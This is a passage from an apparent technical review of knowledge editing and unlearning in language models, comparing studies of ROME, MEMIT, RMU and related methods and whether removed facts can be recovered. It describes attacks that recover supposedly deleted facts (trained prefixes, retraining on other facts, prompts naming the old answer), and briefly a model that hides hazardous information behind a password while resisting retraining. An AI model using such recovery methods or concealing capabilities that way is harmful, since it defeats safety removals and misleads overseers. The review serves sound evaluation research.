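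Training used the old answers to the 1,000 training facts and the unedited model's predictions for them. The prefix can't simply have memorised the answers it later produced, because it was tested on held-out facts. If the training facts don't mention a particular footballer, for example, the prefix can't have learned that footballer's position from them.

But the prefix could have learned which answers are common for each relation. The experiment follows Holmov and colleagues' setup, where 1,000 training facts cover ten relations and have only 174 different old answers. A prefix that made the model favour common positions for footballers, or common languages for writers, would match some held-out answers without recovering anything about the individuals. Baser and colleagues don't report how often this would happen, and they don't test relations absent from training. A useful control would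 be to train a prefix in the same way and ask about people who weren't in the model's own training data.

The 80% counts matches with the unedited model's top prediction, whether or not that prediction was true, so it shows how far the old behaviour returned, not the share of true facts recovered. In a separate test without any edits, a language model acting as judge marked only 22% of GPT-2 XL's answers correct, 33% of GPT-J's and 53% of Llama 3's.

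Prefixes trained on edited models also improved the unedited ones, so they do more than undo edits. Average accuracy rose from 35.8% to 55.1% according to the judge, and from 21.1% to 50.9% under a stricter rule that the reply must begin with the expected answer. The larger gain under the stricter rule suggests that the prefixes partly teach the model to answer directly. They may also help it retrieve facts that it knows but doesn't normally state.

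Measurements inside the models give better evidence that the prefix bypasses the edit. The effect of an edit depends on the subject's key, which changes with the text before the subject. The prefix shifted the key enough to shrink MEMIT's contribution by 82% in GPT-2 XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. When the edited and unedited models both received the prefix, their hidden states at the final token had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 without it.

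But a weaker edit isn't enough on its own to bring back the answer. The edit's contribution shrank by similar amounts for facts the prefix recovered and facts it didn't, so Baser and colleagues don't claim to have shown what causes the recovery.

### Prompts that name the old answer

An edited model can also return to its old answer without any training. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025), Xie, Cao and colleagues describe a model edited to say that Donald Trump, instead of Joe Biden, is the president of the United States. The model gives the new answer to the usual prompt, but goes back to Biden if the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The researchers call an edit superficial when added context brings back the old answer.

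They tried three kinds of context: a short encyclopedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer. All three editing methods had an efficacy of 100% on the same facts.

| Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
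| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Xie and colleagues built the test by editing facts with ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND, and keeping only the cases in which an edited model had returned to the old answer. So these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary edit would fail, but they do show that a method can have high efficacy and still leave models that often return to the old answer on difficult prompts.

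They are also weak evidence of what the weights retain, because every context contains the old answer. In one example, the word "Apple" appears ten times before the prompt "Tim Cook is employed by". A model could copy "Apple" from the context even if its weights held nothing about Tim Cook. Naming a different wrong company in the context would help distinguish copying from recall, because a model that answered with that company would be copying.

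Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to particular attention heads in the later layers, which add the old answer to the final token. Switching off these heads in the Llama model edited by ROME lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore contribute to the reversals, but they could do so by copying a word from the context. In the early layers, the context weakened the new answer at the subject's last token but did not make the old answer stronger than the new one. This fits copying better than a revival of the stored fact.

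The failure still matters to anyone who uses an edited model, since real conversations often mention outdated information. But the mask and the prefix provide better evidence about whether the old fact is still stored, because neither puts the old answer in the prompt.

### Retraining on other facts

Ordinary relearning tests have a similar problem. If an attacker retrains a model on the deleted facts and the model then answers correctly, the training may have taught it those facts again. Researchers can count the training steps this takes, but they need to compare that count with the number required for a model that never learned the facts.

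Deeb and Roger test whether facts remain in a model's weights after removal. They remove a set of independent facts, retrain the model on some of them (T), and test it on the rest (V). Learning when one event took place doesn't reveal when an unrelated one did, so if accuracy on V rises well above guessing, the answers must have already been in the weights. Training on T can uncover them because many removal methods suppress all the facts in much the same way, so undoing the suppression for some facts undoes it for others.

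They measure the result as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the treated model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

If the treated model reaches 72% and the original 80%, the recovery rate is 90%. We shouldn't expect the rate to fall to zero, because the test is multiple choice. With four options, a model that only guessed would score about 25%, which in this example gives a rate of 31%.

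The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three fine-tuning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data, and training on wrong answers. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and a set of questions on hazardous knowledge from which the researchers had removed overlapping items. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. For everything the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% when removal had lowered its accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, retraining brought back most of the event years.

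Two controls make these figures convincing. In the first, Deeb and Roger invented people with random years of birth and retrained a model on some of them, none of whom had appeared in its earlier training. Its accuracy on the held-out people reached at most 31.2%, so retraining itself supplied almost none of the information. In the second, they created a model in which they knew the information was hidden. They taught it the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the answers. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

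The invented birthdays also gave a different result from the real facts. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. Only RMU still had a high recovery rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by a short round of fine-tuning are more superficial and easier to remove. They tested only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks like TOFU, which rely on invented facts. A method that removes these may still leave facts from the original training in place.

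This experiment didn't include edits such as ROME. The closest evidence comes from the relearning tests of concept edits described earlier. Relearning completely undid MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits in Llama 3.1 but had less effect on models edited with EMBER. However, facts about a single concept aren't independent, so some of that recovery could be inference from the new text.

A reader raised a related objection to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post by Roger (2024) about the experiment. If someone cut everything about Harry Potter out of a model, the gap might be so distinctive that a little training on the subject would let the model recover the rest. One reply was that an attacker could exploit such a gap too. For example, if an editor replaced every fact with its opposite, anyone who noticed could reverse the answers. By the definition of removal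 used here, a model whose gap reveals the missing facts still contains the information. The objection is stronger when the new training text itself helps the model infer the missing facts, which is why the test needs independent facts.

### Looking for traces in the weights

In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong and colleagues (2024) look for value vectors in the MLP layers that carry a recognisable concept, and check whether an unlearning method changes them. If a vector is intact, the method may have suppressed the concept elsewhere in the network rather than removed it. Deeb and Roger cite this work among earlier evidence that unlearning methods leave information behind.

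A changed vector is harder to interpret because other weights may hold the same knowledge. The test also becomes less reliable if developers design a method to change the vectors that the test inspects. A reply in the discussion of Roger's post gives this as a reason for caution and expresses more confidence in retraining.

### When an attack fails

Retraining can also fail to recover information that is still in the model. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model. Retraining on some of the facts would then recover only those, and the others would stay hidden. The test is also hard to apply to a general skill such as programming, because training on some tasks teaches the model to do others even if the original skill is gone.

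The result of an attack also depends on how much effort goes into it. RepNoise is designed to make a model hard to retrain on harmful material. Deeb and Roger trained a RepNoise-treated model with many learning rates and training lengths, and eventually reached about the same accuracy as when they trained the original model. With fewer attempts, they might have reported that the information was gone.

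The discussion under the post describes a more extreme possibility, in which a developer trains a model to reveal hazardous information only when the prompt contains a password, and also makes the model resistant to retraining. People without the password could then fail to extract the information even with full access to the weights, although the model would still contain it.

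## Do edits follow meaning or particular words?

Masks, trained prefixes and retraining are deliberate attacks, but an edit can also fail when someone asks about the fact in a different way. If an edit changes the fact itself, the model should give the new answer however the question is worded, and stop giving it when the meaning of the prompt is reversed. If the edit only ties a name to an answer, the model may give that answer even where it makes no sense.

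### Adding the word "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with negation. In one of their examples, a model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and an edit changes the answer to "English". They then changed the end of the prompt to "is not". If the edit follows meaning, the model should not complete the negated prompt with "English".

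They also tested a negated edit, making the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". That sentence doesn't identify her mother language, so the edit should give the model no new reason to answer "English" to the prompt without "not".

The experiment tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT and PRUNE. The researchers made 2,000 edits for each of four datasets, in batches of 100, and counted how often the model's output exactly matched the edited answer. The table shows the percentages for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B.

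| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" (should be high) | Edit "is", test "is not" (should be low) | Edit "is not", test "is not" (should be high) | Edit "is not", test "is" (should be low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

On CounterFact, the edited answer still appeared in 67% to 77% of the negated tests across all nine methods. On Wiki-Counterfact, it appeared in 4% to 8%. The paper's text says the scores for contradictory pairs are usually higher on Wiki-Counterfact than elsewhere, but its results table shows much lower scores there. The claim that every method collapses on every dataset is therefore too strong, although reversed edits did badly on Wiki-Counterfact too.

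### Is the edit a shortcut?

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack on an image classifier, in which faint noise that means nothing to a person makes the network label a panda as a gibbon. Both procedures search for a small change that produces a chosen output, so the researchers suspect that editing also finds shortcuts that bypass meaning. The search for the new value rewards "English" after "is" but does not penalise "English" after "is not".

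The structure of a transformer helps explain this failure. Attention can't draw on later tokens, so MEMIT's edit has exactly the same effect at "Darrieux" whether the next words are "is" or "is not". Only the computation from "not" onward can take the negation into account, and a strong enough signal from the subject, like the one Holmov and colleagues measured, could outweigh the negation.

But some of these errors may come from the original model rather than the edit. If the unedited model completes both "is" and "is not" with "French", the edit has replaced "French" with "English" in a model that already failed to handle "not". To find out, researchers would have to measure how often the unedited model gives the old answer after "is not". If it did so in about 70% of cases, the edited model would be no worse at negation than the original. If it almost never did, the edit would be the cause.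 Liu and colleagues don't report this control.

How often the unedited model gives the edited answer is a less important baseline. Before the edit, "is not English" is true of Darrieux, so an unedited model could sometimes give that answer because it is correct. But many other languages would also be correct, and an unedited model would be unlikely to pick the editor's chosen answer for more than two thirds of the facts. The edits probably caused most of these outputs, though the model's own weakness with negation may have contributed.

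The low score on Wiki-Counterfact doesn't show that the models understood "not" there. After MEMIT edits, the new answer was still more likely than the old one in 80.3% of negated tests on Wiki-Counterfact, compared with 91.4% on CounterFact. These figures are the usual efficacy score, which is more lenient than an exact match. On Wiki-Counterfact, though, the model usually produced neither answer. The edits were weaker on this dataset to begin with, exact matches are harder for long answers such as "British Broadcasting Corporation", and the wording of the prompts may also matter. The paper doesn't test which of these explains the difference between the datasets.

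Edits differ from adversarial noise in that they usually carry over to paraphrases, which a meaningless trigger for one exact prompt would not do. The results fit a less drastic explanation, that the edit creates a real association between a subject and an answer, but the rest of the sentence has too little influence on when the model uses it.

### Judging a statement true or false

An edited model might repeat "English" because the edit made that word likely, so Liu and colleagues also gave the model the complete statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and told it to reply only "True" or "False".

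After MEMIT edited Qwen2.5 7B, the model gave the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but scored only 37.3% on the true-or-false test. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT's scores were 98.2% and 64.6%. AlphaEdit's scores on Llama were closer together, at 95.6% and 76.5%, so the gap varies a lot with the model and the method. On Wiki-Counterfact, AlphaEdit's two scores on Llama were almost identical, at 65.4% and 65.8%.

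The scoring makes the second number hard to interpret. The researchers left out facts that the model labelled true both before and after the edit, and facts for which it answered neither "true" nor "false" before the edit. They kept facts whose label changed from true to false, which count as failures. The test also contains no statements that the edited model should label false, so a model that labelled everything true would get a perfect score.

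One result suggests that this is a real problem. With EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, Qwen gave the new answer for only 38.2% of MQuAKE prompts but scored 74.1% on the true-or-false test. It seems unlikely that the edits taught the model to recognise so many facts that it couldn't state. A stricter test would also present the old statement, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", and count an edit as successful only if the model accepted the new statement and rejected the old one. It would also check how well the unedited model judges facts that it can state.

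### One fact in four formats

For removal, the equivalent failure is a model that no longer states a fact but can still use it in another kind of answer. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, tested this with questions about 200 well-known people. They used four formats:

- a direct question, such as what Stephen King's profession is
- a sentence with a blank to fill in
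- a multiple-choice question, answered with a letter
- a question whose answer the model has to spell out character by character

The fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions cover the same facts, as do the direct and spelled-out questions, so a difference within either pair comes from the format. Spelling matters because a model normally produces a word like "author" as one token. When it writes the letters separately, it uses different tokens, whose probabilities the unlearning method may never have lowered.

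The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that Llama 3 8B assigns to the correct answer. The first four methods are forms of fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to prefer a refusal to its original answer.

| Method | Direct question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 42.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 36.3 |
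| Negative preference optimisation | 24.5 | 36.1 | 57.5 | 35.1 |
| Training to refuse | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 | 34.3 |
| DPO | 23.5 | 56.3 | 68.3 | 37.5 |
| ROCR | 13.1 | 31.3 | 54.0 | 30.3 |

Training the model to refuse direct questions lowered the probability of a correct answer by 58% in that format but by only 6% in multiple choice. It also lowered the probability of correct answers to direct questions about other people by 48%, so the model had partly learned to refuse a type of question. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, which train on ordinary text, transferred better to fill-in-the-blank questions but had much less effect on multiple-choice and spelled-out answers.

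ROCR, the method that Ye and colleagues propose, edits the weights without any training. It tries to change whom the model recognises when it reads a name. To make the model treat "Stephen King" as "Donald Trump", the editor averages the hidden states at the end of each name over five sentences, giving h_f for King and h_t for Trump. If v_f is the layer's present output for King, the new output is

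v_r = v_f + (h_t − h_f)

The editor then writes this value into one MLP layer, using a projection like AlphaEdit's to protect other keys. It doesn't need to search for the new value because it can read both hidden states directly from the model. Once the protected keys are collected, each edit takes seconds.

ROCR had the lowest score in every format on Llama and lowered the scores for other people by at most 8%. Redirecting a whole person therefore generalises better than training on one kind of text. But after the edit, the model still gave the correct multiple-choice answer an average probability of 54%, down from 71.5%. As with the concept edits tested alongside EMBER, the model was better at recognising an answer than at producing it.

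The redirection also depends on the name, because it changes the layer's response to "Stephen King". It has no direct effect on a question that names one of his books and asks who wrote it. The facts may be untouched, so the edit counts as suppression under the definitions used here.

### An example from image generators

The same dependence on words is easier to see in pictures. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn a text prompt into vectors, one per token, which guide the image through attention layers. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the matrices that read these vectors. Like MEMIT, it solves a least-squares problem:

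make ‖Wc − W₀c\*‖² + (sum over concepts to keep of ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²) as small as possible

W₀ is the original matrix, c is the vector for the unwanted concept, c\* is the vector for a harmless substitute, and each cⱼ is the vector for a concept to keep.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, used UCE to replace "golf ball" with "sphere". An image classifier recognised a golf ball in 99% of the original model's pictures and 56% of the edited model's. For eight of the ten objects they tested, recognition fell to 6% or less after editing.

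The cause was in UCE's published code, which takes the vector of only the last token in a phrase. The edit had replaced "ball" and left "golf" alone, so the model was in effect drawing a "golf sphere", which looks much like a golf ball. "Cassette player" had the same problem, and 12% of its pictures were still recognisable. In a name like "Van Gogh", the last word carries most of the meaning, so using only the last token does little harm.

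Zhang and colleagues report that editing every token in the phrase lowered the figure for golf balls to 2%. But they give the starting value as 12%, which is the figure for cassette players in their main results, so it's unclear which object the improvement is for. Their explanation is still plausible, and ROME and MEMIT may have the same weakness, because they too edit at the last token of a name even when an earlier one matters more.

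### What follows from a fact

Changing a fact should also change whatever depends on it. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would be in France, and visitors would pay for tickets in euros. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects and often test for them with multi-hop questions, which combine several facts. An example is "What is the currency of the country where the Space Needle stands?"

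Edits do poorly on such tests. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, treat this as a known result, citing work on ripple effects by Cohen and colleagues and on multi-hop questions by Zhong and colleagues, who built MQuAKE. One possible reason is that edits take effect too late in the model's processing. To answer the question about currency, the model has to work out the city early enough for later layers to look up the country and its currency. An edit that makes "Paris" likely as the next word may not make the city available that early.

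The model may also have stored the consequences separately, as Iofinova and Alistarh's small model apparently did with many people's employers and towns. An edit to one stored fact can't be expected to change another that the model doesn't derive from it.

If an edit meant to remove a fact has no ripple effect on related facts, the model can still leak the information. For example, a model that no longer names Seattle as the location of the Space Needle, but still places it in Washington State on Puget Sound, gives away most of the answer.

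An edit can also spread too far. In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method that fine-tunes the model, on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters. They used GPT-4o to arrange facts from biology, economics, history and physics in graphs, from broad concepts down to specific applications. In one example, they change the year of the DNA double helix's discovery from 1953 to 1955. The update has spread too far if the year of an RNA discovery also changes, and has fallen short if the model still answers 1953.

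GPT-4o graded the models' open-ended answers, and the rate of over-spreading was 35% with editing and 15% with unlearning. Incomplete forgetting was more common with unlearning, at 35% compared with 20%. Editing also produced more contradictions, where the model supported both the old fact and the new one, at 30% compared with 12%. The researchers trained ReLearn towards the new fact as well, so both methods were replacing facts in this experiment. The result is therefore weak evidence of how either method spreads when the aim is only to delete.

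Their measurements on multi-hop questions are much weaker evidence for the same contrast, because they use opposite scores for the two methods:

over-spreading by editing = 1 − multi-hop accuracy

under-spreading by unlearning = multi-hop accuracy

If both methods left a model with 75% accuracy on these questions, editing would get an over-spreading score of 25% and unlearning an under-spreading score of 75%, even though the two models did equally well. The reported scores are about 18% to 28% for over-spreading and 72% to 82% for under-spreading, which is what similar accuracy would produce. A wrong multi-hop answer can also mean that the edit didn't spread far enough. Over-spreading is worst for broad concepts according to the paper's introduction, but for specific ones according to its results section.

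The model's answers also depended on the direction of the question. Asking when scientists discovered the double helix tests the fact directly, while asking which molecule's structure they determined in that year tests it in reverse. As Luo and colleagues trained the model on more examples, its answers to direct questions changed at first and then levelled off or got worse. Its answers to reversed questions stayed much the same, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it kept old knowledge that contradicts the update.

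### Which facts have to go?

These tests assume that each question has a known correct answer after an edit. Hase and colleagues argue that the correct answer is often undefined. If a model is edited to treat Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau as compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Philosophers have proposed ways of choosing the possible world closest to the real one, but have not agreed on a method that settles such cases.

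Telling a model "not X" (a negative update) doesn't determine what it should say instead. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, for example, there would be many other possible addresses and little reason to prefer one.

Removal doesn't always require an answer to that question. A developer who wants a model to be ignorant of the prime minister's address doesn't need it to believe in another one. The model could spread its probability over the possible addresses, as it would if it had never seen the information. But the objection returns when other facts imply the deleted one. Suppose a model knows three things:

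1. Anna works at the town's only hospital.
2. The town's only hospital is St Mary's.
3. Anna therefore works at St Mary's.

Deleting only the third fact doesn't keep Anna's workplace secret, because the model can infer it from the other two. The editor also has to remove the first fact, the second, or the model's ability to combine them, and the request doesn't determine which. Under theories of belief revision, the editor should give up whatever has the least explanatory value, but Hase and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted account of how to do this.

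Many implications of an edited fact are also only probable. If a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate, its estimate of the chance that the species is venomous should change, but even experts may disagree about how much. A benchmark with one correct answer for each related question can't represent this. It's also unclear whose beliefs an edit should change, because a language model can write in the voices of many people who disagree. Hase and colleagues suggest that this could be one reason edits don't carry over between contexts.

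Edits can fail to update related facts correctly even when the right update is known. Hase and colleagues tested this by generating a training text with fixed dependencies between facts. For example, a person who studied at a school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. They trained a language model on the text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate the correct probability of every related fact after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from the correct ones.

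### Removing everything about one person

Another response to the objection is to make the request broader. If a model should forget everything about Jackie Chan, nobody has to decide which of his films or roles may stay. Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, adapt MEMIT for this purpose. Their method, CAE, works as follows:

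1. Collect facts about the person from Wikidata, a public database, and turn them into prompts with several wordings.
2. Record the key that each prompt produces at the end of the person's name, and keep the prompts whose keys cover most of the variation.
3. For each remaining prompt j, search for a change δⱼ to the hidden state hⱼ that makes the model answer that it doesn't know.
4. Combine the changes into one update with MEMIT's formula and spread it over several layers.

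If the editor handled every prompt separately, the changes could point in different directions and partly cancel out. The search in step 3 therefore minimises

−log P("unknown" | prompt j) + λ‖(hⱼ + δⱼ) − (average edited state for the earlier prompts)‖²

The second term pulls the edited states together, so that questions about birthplace and films all lead to much the same "unknown" state.

Han and colleagues tested CAE on 100 people from RWKU, removing the model's knowledge of one person at a time. The table gives scores in per cent. The target score combines fill-in-the-blank, direct and adversarial questions about the person, and the neighbour score covers closely related facts that the model should keep.

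| Method | Llama 3 8B, target | Llama 3 8B, neighbours | Llama 3.1 8B, target | Llama 3.1 8B, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 | 67.9 | 79.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.1 | 84.1 | 62.4 | 79.5 |
| EMMET | 29.0 | 79.9 | 36.8 | 74.8 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 | 31.9 | 72.2 |
| CAE | 15.9 | 72.2 | 19.8 | 64.7 |

CAE removed more than the other editing methods on both models, but it also did the most damage to related facts. On Llama 3.1, its target score was 12 points lower than MEMIT's and its neighbour score was 7.5 points lower. Han and colleagues say CAE preserves neighbouring knowledge better than earlier approaches. It does preserve more than some fine-tuning and prompting methods, but less than the other editing methods in the table.

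CAE also did worse on questions that don't name the person, such as those that use a synonym. The edit acts at the last token of the name, so a question that identifies Jackie Chan by description may not produce the keys that trigger the edit.

The broader request also leaves the boundary unclear. Jackie Chan's role in *Rush Hour* is a fact about both him and the film, so someone still has to decide whether the model should name him when a user asks who was in the cast.

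## What happens when an edited model writes freely?

Chatbots usually reply in several sentences, but most tests of edits look at much less text, often a single word. An edited model may give the new answer and contradict it a sentence later, or it may write neither answer, even though it assigns the new one a higher probability than the old one. If the aim is removal, a test needs to check the whole reply for the old information.

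### How short tests overstate success

The most lenient tests, such as CounterFact's efficacy score, only compare the probabilities of the new and old answers.

Tests of longer answers can be too lenient in another way. Many use teacher forcing, which means that they feed the model the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. Suppose an editor wants a model to name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics, and each of his three names is one token. If the model's first choice is "Albert", the test marks that token wrong but then supplies "Wilhelm", and the model correctly continues with "Conrad" and "Röntgen". It scores two out of three, although a user would have read "Albert Einstein".

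These tests also stop where the correct answer would end. They miss anything the model would have added, including the old answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much these choices matter. They edited models, one edit at a time, to correct their wrong answers to 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. Under the usual tests, about 96% of edits succeed. When Llama 2 7B wrote its own answers and another language model judged them, the average success rate across six methods was 38.5%.

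That average combines very different methods. GRACE and WISE, which add new components to a model without changing its original weights, scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The locate-then-edit methods ROME and MEMIT scored 58.5% and 55.2%, and both reached about 88% on CounterFact facts in Llama 3 8B. Free writing therefore lowers the scores of these two methods, but a single edit often still works.

The researchers also changed the test one step at a time, using 3,000 of their questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. The figures are success rates in per cent.

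| Test | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, output cut to the right length | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own earlier tokens | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Language model judges the whole answer, instead of counting matching tokens | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Output continues until the model stops | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

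Letting the model finish caused the largest drop in score for all three methods. Some models gave the right name and then repeated it over and over, and others followed it with a false claim. The edit may not be responsible for all of this, because a model without chat training often keeps writing after it has answered. The size of this drop is also uncertain, since ROME scored 69% and MEMIT 65% in a larger test with the same model and benchmark.

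An edit may also depend on the format of the prompt used to make it. In an experiment from *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, researchers edited a model's answers to questions such as who designed Villa Kampen. They then gave the model the start of a sentence to complete, "The architect of Villa Kampen is". In about 70% of the cases where the edit had worked for the question, the model failed to produce the new answer.

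### Requiring the new answer without the old one

In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a stricter rule, under which an edit succeeds only if the new answer appears within 50 tokens and the old one doesn't.

The study made 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of several methods. MEND, which trains a second network to compute the weight changes, scored 51.5% when the test compared probabilities and 1.8% under the strict rule. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights, fell from 68.8% to 0.4%. MEND's 51.5% already suggested a problem, since choosing at random between two answers would score about 50%.

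These low scores don't necessarily mean that the old answers came back, because the strict rule also fails a model that writes neither answer. Someone who only wants information removed might be satisfied with that. A model can also mention the old answer without disclosing the removed fact. In one example, an edited model gave Jalil Lespert's mother tongue as Dutch and added that he understood French. The edit fails because the reply mentions French, although the model no longer calls it his mother tongue. In a clearer relapse, an edited model placed Melilla in Europe, then described it as the northernmost city in Africa.

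Under the strict rule, MEMIT succeeded on 90.9% of CounterFact prompts, compared with 1.3% for the unedited model. It scored 48.7% on zsRE's questions.

### How earlier text brings back the old answer

A question in a real conversation usually follows other text. To test how that text affects an edited model, Park and colleagues built CHED, a benchmark that places a sentence before each prompt. They used Wikidata to find words connected to the subject, the old answer or the new answer, and had a language model write a short sentence around each word. For example, if an edit changes Tim Cook's employer from Apple to Amazon, the sentence before the prompt might mention the iPhone.

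The table shows percentage success rates under the strict rule after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. PMET, JEEP and EMMET are relatives of MEMIT, and FT-M fine-tunes one layer.

| Method | No earlier text | Sentence related to the old answer | Sentence naming the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 72.7 | 46.4 |
| PMET | 79.1 | 57.6 | 36.0 |
| JEEP | 73.5 | 56.0 | 35.9 |
| FT-M | 73.7 | 63.7 | 67.0 |
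| EMMET | 94.2 | 90.5 | 78.0 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 83.1 | 55.4 |

When the earlier sentence contains the old answer, the model may copy it, as in the tests by Xie and colleagues. The related sentences are better evidence because they almost never contain the old answer, but they aren't conclusive. A sentence about the iPhone makes "Apple" more likely for reasons unrelated to Tim Cook, and the strict rule counts any mention of the old answer.

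A shorter test, with ten tokens of output, used random sentences as a control. MEMIT's success rate was 92.4% after a random sentence and 86.5% after one related to the old answer. When the sentence came from the user in a chat, the rates were 87.4% and 73.9%. Related content therefore lowered the success rate more in a user's message than in text that the model treated as its own. Park and colleagues speculate that chat training makes models pay more attention to what users write.

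CoRE, their own method, tries to make an edit less sensitive to earlier text. It follows MEMIT but runs the prompt after several different sentences during the search for the new value, and adds a penalty for differences between the resulting hidden states:

penalty = λ / (L × D) × (sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of sentences and all L layers)

D is the number of values in a hidden state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With CoRE, a related sentence caused a loss of 9 points instead of 18. The loss was even smaller with EMMET, but its edits ruined the model's other abilities.

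### Small risks over a long reply

Suppose each sentence a model writes about someone has a 1% chance of disclosing a removed fact, independently of the other sentences. The chance that at least one of 50 sentences discloses a removed fact is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%.

Treating sentences as independent is only an approximation, because each sentence influences the next. A model that has named someone's old employer once is likely to name it again, which concentrates the disclosures in fewer replies. If the average risk is 1% per sentence, the chance that a 50-sentence reply discloses the fact can be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if one reply in a hundred discloses the fact in every sentence and the others never do, and 50% if no reply discloses it more than once.

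The risk can also change as the reply goes on. The results with related sentences suggest that it rises once the text mentions something connected to the old answer. Independence is a better assumption for 50 separate replies to the same prompt, which an attacker can easily request.

### Contradictions in whole articles

*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) tests edited models by having them write pairs of short articles. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, the model writes one article about the tower and one about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. The articles should agree with the edit, with each other and with facts that the edit doesn't affect.

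The table gives average ratings for Llama 2 7B on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better. A trained classifier assigned the ratings. The first two columns cover only the article about the edited subject.

| Method | Agrees with the edit | Keeps other facts | Articles agree with each other | Reads naturally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
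| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

Articles written after ROME and MEMIT edits reflected the edit most reliably, but they also contained more errors about other facts. Rosati and colleagues conclude that these two methods change unrelated facts much more than the others do. In this model, however, fine-tuning changed them almost as much.

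Scores on short tests had almost no correlation (−0.08 to 0.05) with whether an article kept other facts. The ratings are uncertain because the researchers checked them against human ratings for only 12 facts, and the human raters often disagreed with one another.

An edit can fail over several sentences. In one article, the model wrote that Nintendo created the iPod and, in the next sentence, that Apple did. If the aim had been to remove the link to Apple, the second sentence would have revealed it. Another edit changed the writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia. The model then described a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s, while the companion article still described the real Guimard. Rosati and colleagues picked these examples from the lowest-rated articles, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

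### Answers with several tokens

Almost all the answers in CounterFact are a single token, so the benchmark barely tests longer ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) tested answers of one to four tokens in ordinary language models, which write from left to right, and in masked diffusion models. Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, usually beginning with the positions where one token is most probable.

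The researchers adapted MEMIT to diffusion models and compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of similar size. The table shows the percentage of the time that the edited model wrote the new answer, for 200 facts of each length.

| Tokens in the answer | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 92 | 100 | 97 |
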